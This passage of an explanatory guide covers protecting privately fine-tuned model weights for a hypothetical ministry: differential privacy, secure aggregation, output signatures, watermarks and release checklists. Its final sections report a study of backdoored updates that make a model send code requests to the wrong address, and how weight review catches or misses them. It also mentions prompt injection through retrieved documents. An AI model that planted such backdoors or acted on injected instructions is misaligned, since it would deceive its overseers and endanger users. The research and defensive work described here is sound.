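Private training seems especially bad at teaching facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then checked its claims about AI products that were mostly absent from that original data. The share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, so the stricter setting taught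 the model nothing measurable about these products. In another test, GPT-2 learned none of the invented facts at ε = 13 or below, even those that appeared 900 times during training.

The privately trained models filled the gaps with false statements. Private training could therefore suit a model that sorts letters by urgency, but a model meant to state the ministry's position on steel might make one up. Researchers are trying to narrow the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning. *DP-SelFT* (Dong, 2026) proposes fine-tuning only selected weights, but still describes the gap as substantial.

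#### Cheaper substitutes

The fine-tuning method also affects how much a given privacy budget protects in practice. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* compared a LoRA adapter with full fine-tuning on computer code, at settings where both models predicted the text equally well. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.6 against the adapter and 0.83 against the fully fine-tuned model.

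Mixing in harmless data is less reliable. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained a model from scratch, doubling the training data with public Reddit comments left a planted phrase's differential score at 3.04. When they continued training an existing model instead, adding comments more than halved the relative score of "Center for Policy Research", but the score was still higher than after retraining. Other phrases' scores changed unpredictably. Training on public data in a separate final round works better, but only against an attacker who hasn't seen the model from just before that round.

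### Limiting access

A hosted service can protect private data by returning fewer probabilities. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues gave an attacker the whole old model but only the new model's most likely tokens. As they shortened the list of tokens, the phrases the attacker recovered resembled the private data less, with no loss to ordinary users.

Some attacks may still work if customers see only a short list of the most likely tokens. Contrastive decoding diffing recovers planted facts by comparing a model with its base. It normally ignores unlikely tokens, so the 20 most likely ones would often be enough. Returning only text would block this version of the attack, but customers could still ask for secrets directly or train a copy on the model's answers.

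Withdrawing old versions works only where the owner controls them. The ministry can switch off its old hosted model when it releases the new one, so that nobody can query the two side by side. But it can't recall the public base model or files that people have already copied.

The best protection for a particular secret is to keep it out of the weights. The ministry could store its quota offer in a database and let the model look it up only for staff with permission. Comparing versions of the model would then reveal nothing about the offer, and an official could change or delete it without updating the model.

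This moves the risk to the software around the model. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list threats to such systems, including faulty permission checks, hidden instructions in retrieved documents, and stored answers that reach the wrong user. They recommend that operators log which documents the system retrieves, so that investigators can trace a leak. Their position paper doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

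#### Protecting joint training

Secure aggregation hides each participant's contribution from the server during joint training. Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three ministries want to send 4, 7 and 1 for one weight, and their pairs agree on 20, 9 and 5:

| Ministry | Real contribution | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 20 + 9 = 33 |
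| B | 7 | 7 − 20 + 5 = −8 |
| C | 1 | 1 − 9 − 5 = −13 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The server learns the total, which it needs to update the model, but not what any individual ministry sent. This should stop attacks that need one participant's gradient, such as TIGER. It wouldn't stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, in which a participant recovered other participants' sentences from the average alone. The attack on saved snapshots would also still work, because every participant receives those snapshots.

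Secure aggregation also doesn't protect an adapter that its owner wants to hide from a training partner. Xie and colleagues copied adapters from the values that other protocols reveal, and concluded that every value that depends on the adapter must stay hidden throughout training. Their protocol, VeilTune, splits each of these values into two random-looking shares, one for each party. The parties run the whole training step on the shares and combine them only at the end, to give the finished adapter to its owner.

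VeilTune was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, but it is slow and transfers a lot of data. Training on 32 short film reviews took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a slower, long-distance connection, and each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. Longer reviews required 20.5 terabytes. The protocol also relies on both parties following the rules and on an independent third party supplying random numbers. It doesn't protect the finished adapter, so if the ministry published it, attackers could still test whether a particular letter was in the training data.

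### Recognising a copy

If the ministry finds a suspicious model online, it may want to prove where the model came from. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that a model's output scores carry a signature of its last layer. Before that layer, almost all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, so every hidden state lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, whose shape depends on the weights.

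Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and a length of 1, and the ministry's last layer multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 3. Every pair of scores (a, b) then satisfies

(a/2)² + (b/3)² = 1.

The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the scores (1.2, 2.4), for which the formula gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A model that multiplies by 4 and 1 instead turns the same hidden state into (2.4, 0.8). The formula gives 1.51 for those scores, so they didn't come from the ministry's model.

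In a test on four open models, each output matched the ellipse of the model that produced it more closely than any other, by several orders of magnitude. A forger would have to work out the ellipse, which takes time proportional to the sixth power of the hidden width, so doubling the width makes the calculation take 64 times as long. The ministry could give the ellipse to a trusted checker without sharing the rest of the model, but the checker could then forge outputs too.

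Token rankings can also serve as a signature, and services can reveal enough of a ranking to identify a model without exposing its last layer. In one test, Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its chat version.

These signatures can show that someone is running the ministry's exact last layer, but they can't show that another model was distilled from the ministry's answers, because a distilled copy has its own last layer. A thief with the real weights could also change the signature by briefly retraining the last layer. Plain text doesn't carry these signatures, so a journalist couldn't use them to check a forged press release.

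#### Marks that a copy can inherit

A mark passes to a distilled copy only if it is in the original model's answers. A watermark puts one there by nudging the model towards certain words, in a pattern that a program can detect across enough text. Finlayson (2026) notes in a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, that watermarks can reappear in models trained on marked text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a method that selects nudges a copy is especially likely to learn, and reports that owners can use them to detect distillation reliably.

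A thief may be able to remove such marks by paraphrasing the model's answers before training on them. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this removes word-level marks while preserving the knowledge in the answers. It proposes placing the mark in how the model interacts with users instead of in its choice of words.

Marks can also make the original model worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) examines marks that appear only in one type of answer, such as answers in French. A stronger mark is easier to detect but lowers the quality of those answers for honest users. If the mark is weak, an investigator can combine evidence from many answers.

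### Stopping the campaign

The channel a message arrives through is usually better evidence of who sent it than the message's style. The ministry could sign its statements with a secret digital key that no one could get by stealing the model. Anyone could then check the signatures using a published key.

This protects only people who check. The Peruvian schools that held events about Ukraine apparently acted on an email from a fake address. Digital signatures also do little against fake leaks, because nobody expects a leaked memo to carry one.

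Olejnik argues that defenders should focus less on restricting access to models and more on finding coordinated conversations and the networks behind them, because propagandists can run capable models privately. He also suggests that unusual consistency across many topics could be a sign of an automated campaign, since the models in his experiments kept steadily to their personas.

Olejnik did not test this on real accounts, so it is unclear how often it would wrongly flag a committed activist or a press office, which is supposed to sound consistent. Platforms could look for many accounts with this pattern, but that wouldn't help with a single private message to an allied negotiator.

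Monitoring by model providers still has value too, since operators such as those behind the International Burke Institute evidently still use hosted models.

### When secrecy blocks inspection

Like an attacker, the ministry's partners may need to compare two versions of a model to find out what changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, calls this task update review. He fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter Gemma model 1,520 times. Some of the updates contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

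A script turned each weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most. GPT-6 Astra compared the list with a short description of what the update was supposed to change. In a second test, the script ran both versions of the model on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely.

| Type of update | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
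| Full fine-tuning, with the main backdoor | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Full fine-tuning, clean | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| LoRA, with the main backdoor | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| LoRA, clean | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Comparing weights worked well for the backdoor that Bulut had designed the page to reveal. But it found none of the 12 backdoors that changed one character of an address, and only 2 of 16 updates with harmful changes that another AI model had proposed. A simple rule-based script did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

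False alarms would also matter if backdoors are rare. If 1 in 100 updates contained a backdoor, a review of the weights would correctly flag about 85 of every 10,000 updates and wrongly flag about 217. Reviewers would need to treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

Shortening output lists and withdrawing old versions would hinder this kind of review as well as theft, just as hiding edits among decoys would. The ministry could avoid this conflict by giving an independent auditor confidential access to both versions.

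Finlayson's lecture includes two related proposals for students to debate, depositing weights with a neutral third party and publishing a hash of each version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes whenever the file does, so users could tell that the model had changed without learning how. Users of a hosted model would still have to trust that the service was running the file it claimed to run.

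### Before the ministry publishes an update

The ministry should first decide whether anyone outside needs the weights. If the model only has to answer questions from the public, a hosted assistant that returns text gives attackers much less to work with. If partners do need the file, the ministry could take these steps:

1. **Remove secrets from the training papers.** It can move quota offers and phone numbers to the database and delete duplicates of whatever sensitive text remains. When Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma 2's training data at different frequencies, the model revealed none that occurred once, 36% of those that occurred five times and 90% of those that occurred ten times.
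2. **Choose a method that leaks less.** A LoRA adapter trained on several months of papers at once is safer than frequent small updates to all the weights. If the model needs to learn a task more than it needs to learn facts, the ministry could also try differential privacy and measure how much accuracy it loses.
3. **Treat earlier releases as public.** Editing Holt's phone number out of the model could draw attention to it, so the ministry should also change the number itself.
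4. **Attack the new version before release.** The ministry can compare it with the base model and every earlier release, and check the results against its own list of secrets, which an outsider doesn't have. It should try to extract the secrets directly. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, one membership test was barely better than chance at predicting which secrets a model would reveal, with an AUC of 0.544. If the quota offer comes out, the ministry can retrain without it.
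5. **Make the release checkable.** It can publish a signed hash and a short description of what the update is meant to change, and let the auditor compare that description with the weights and outputs of both versions. The description should name subjects such as steel tariffs without listing deleted reports or edited names.
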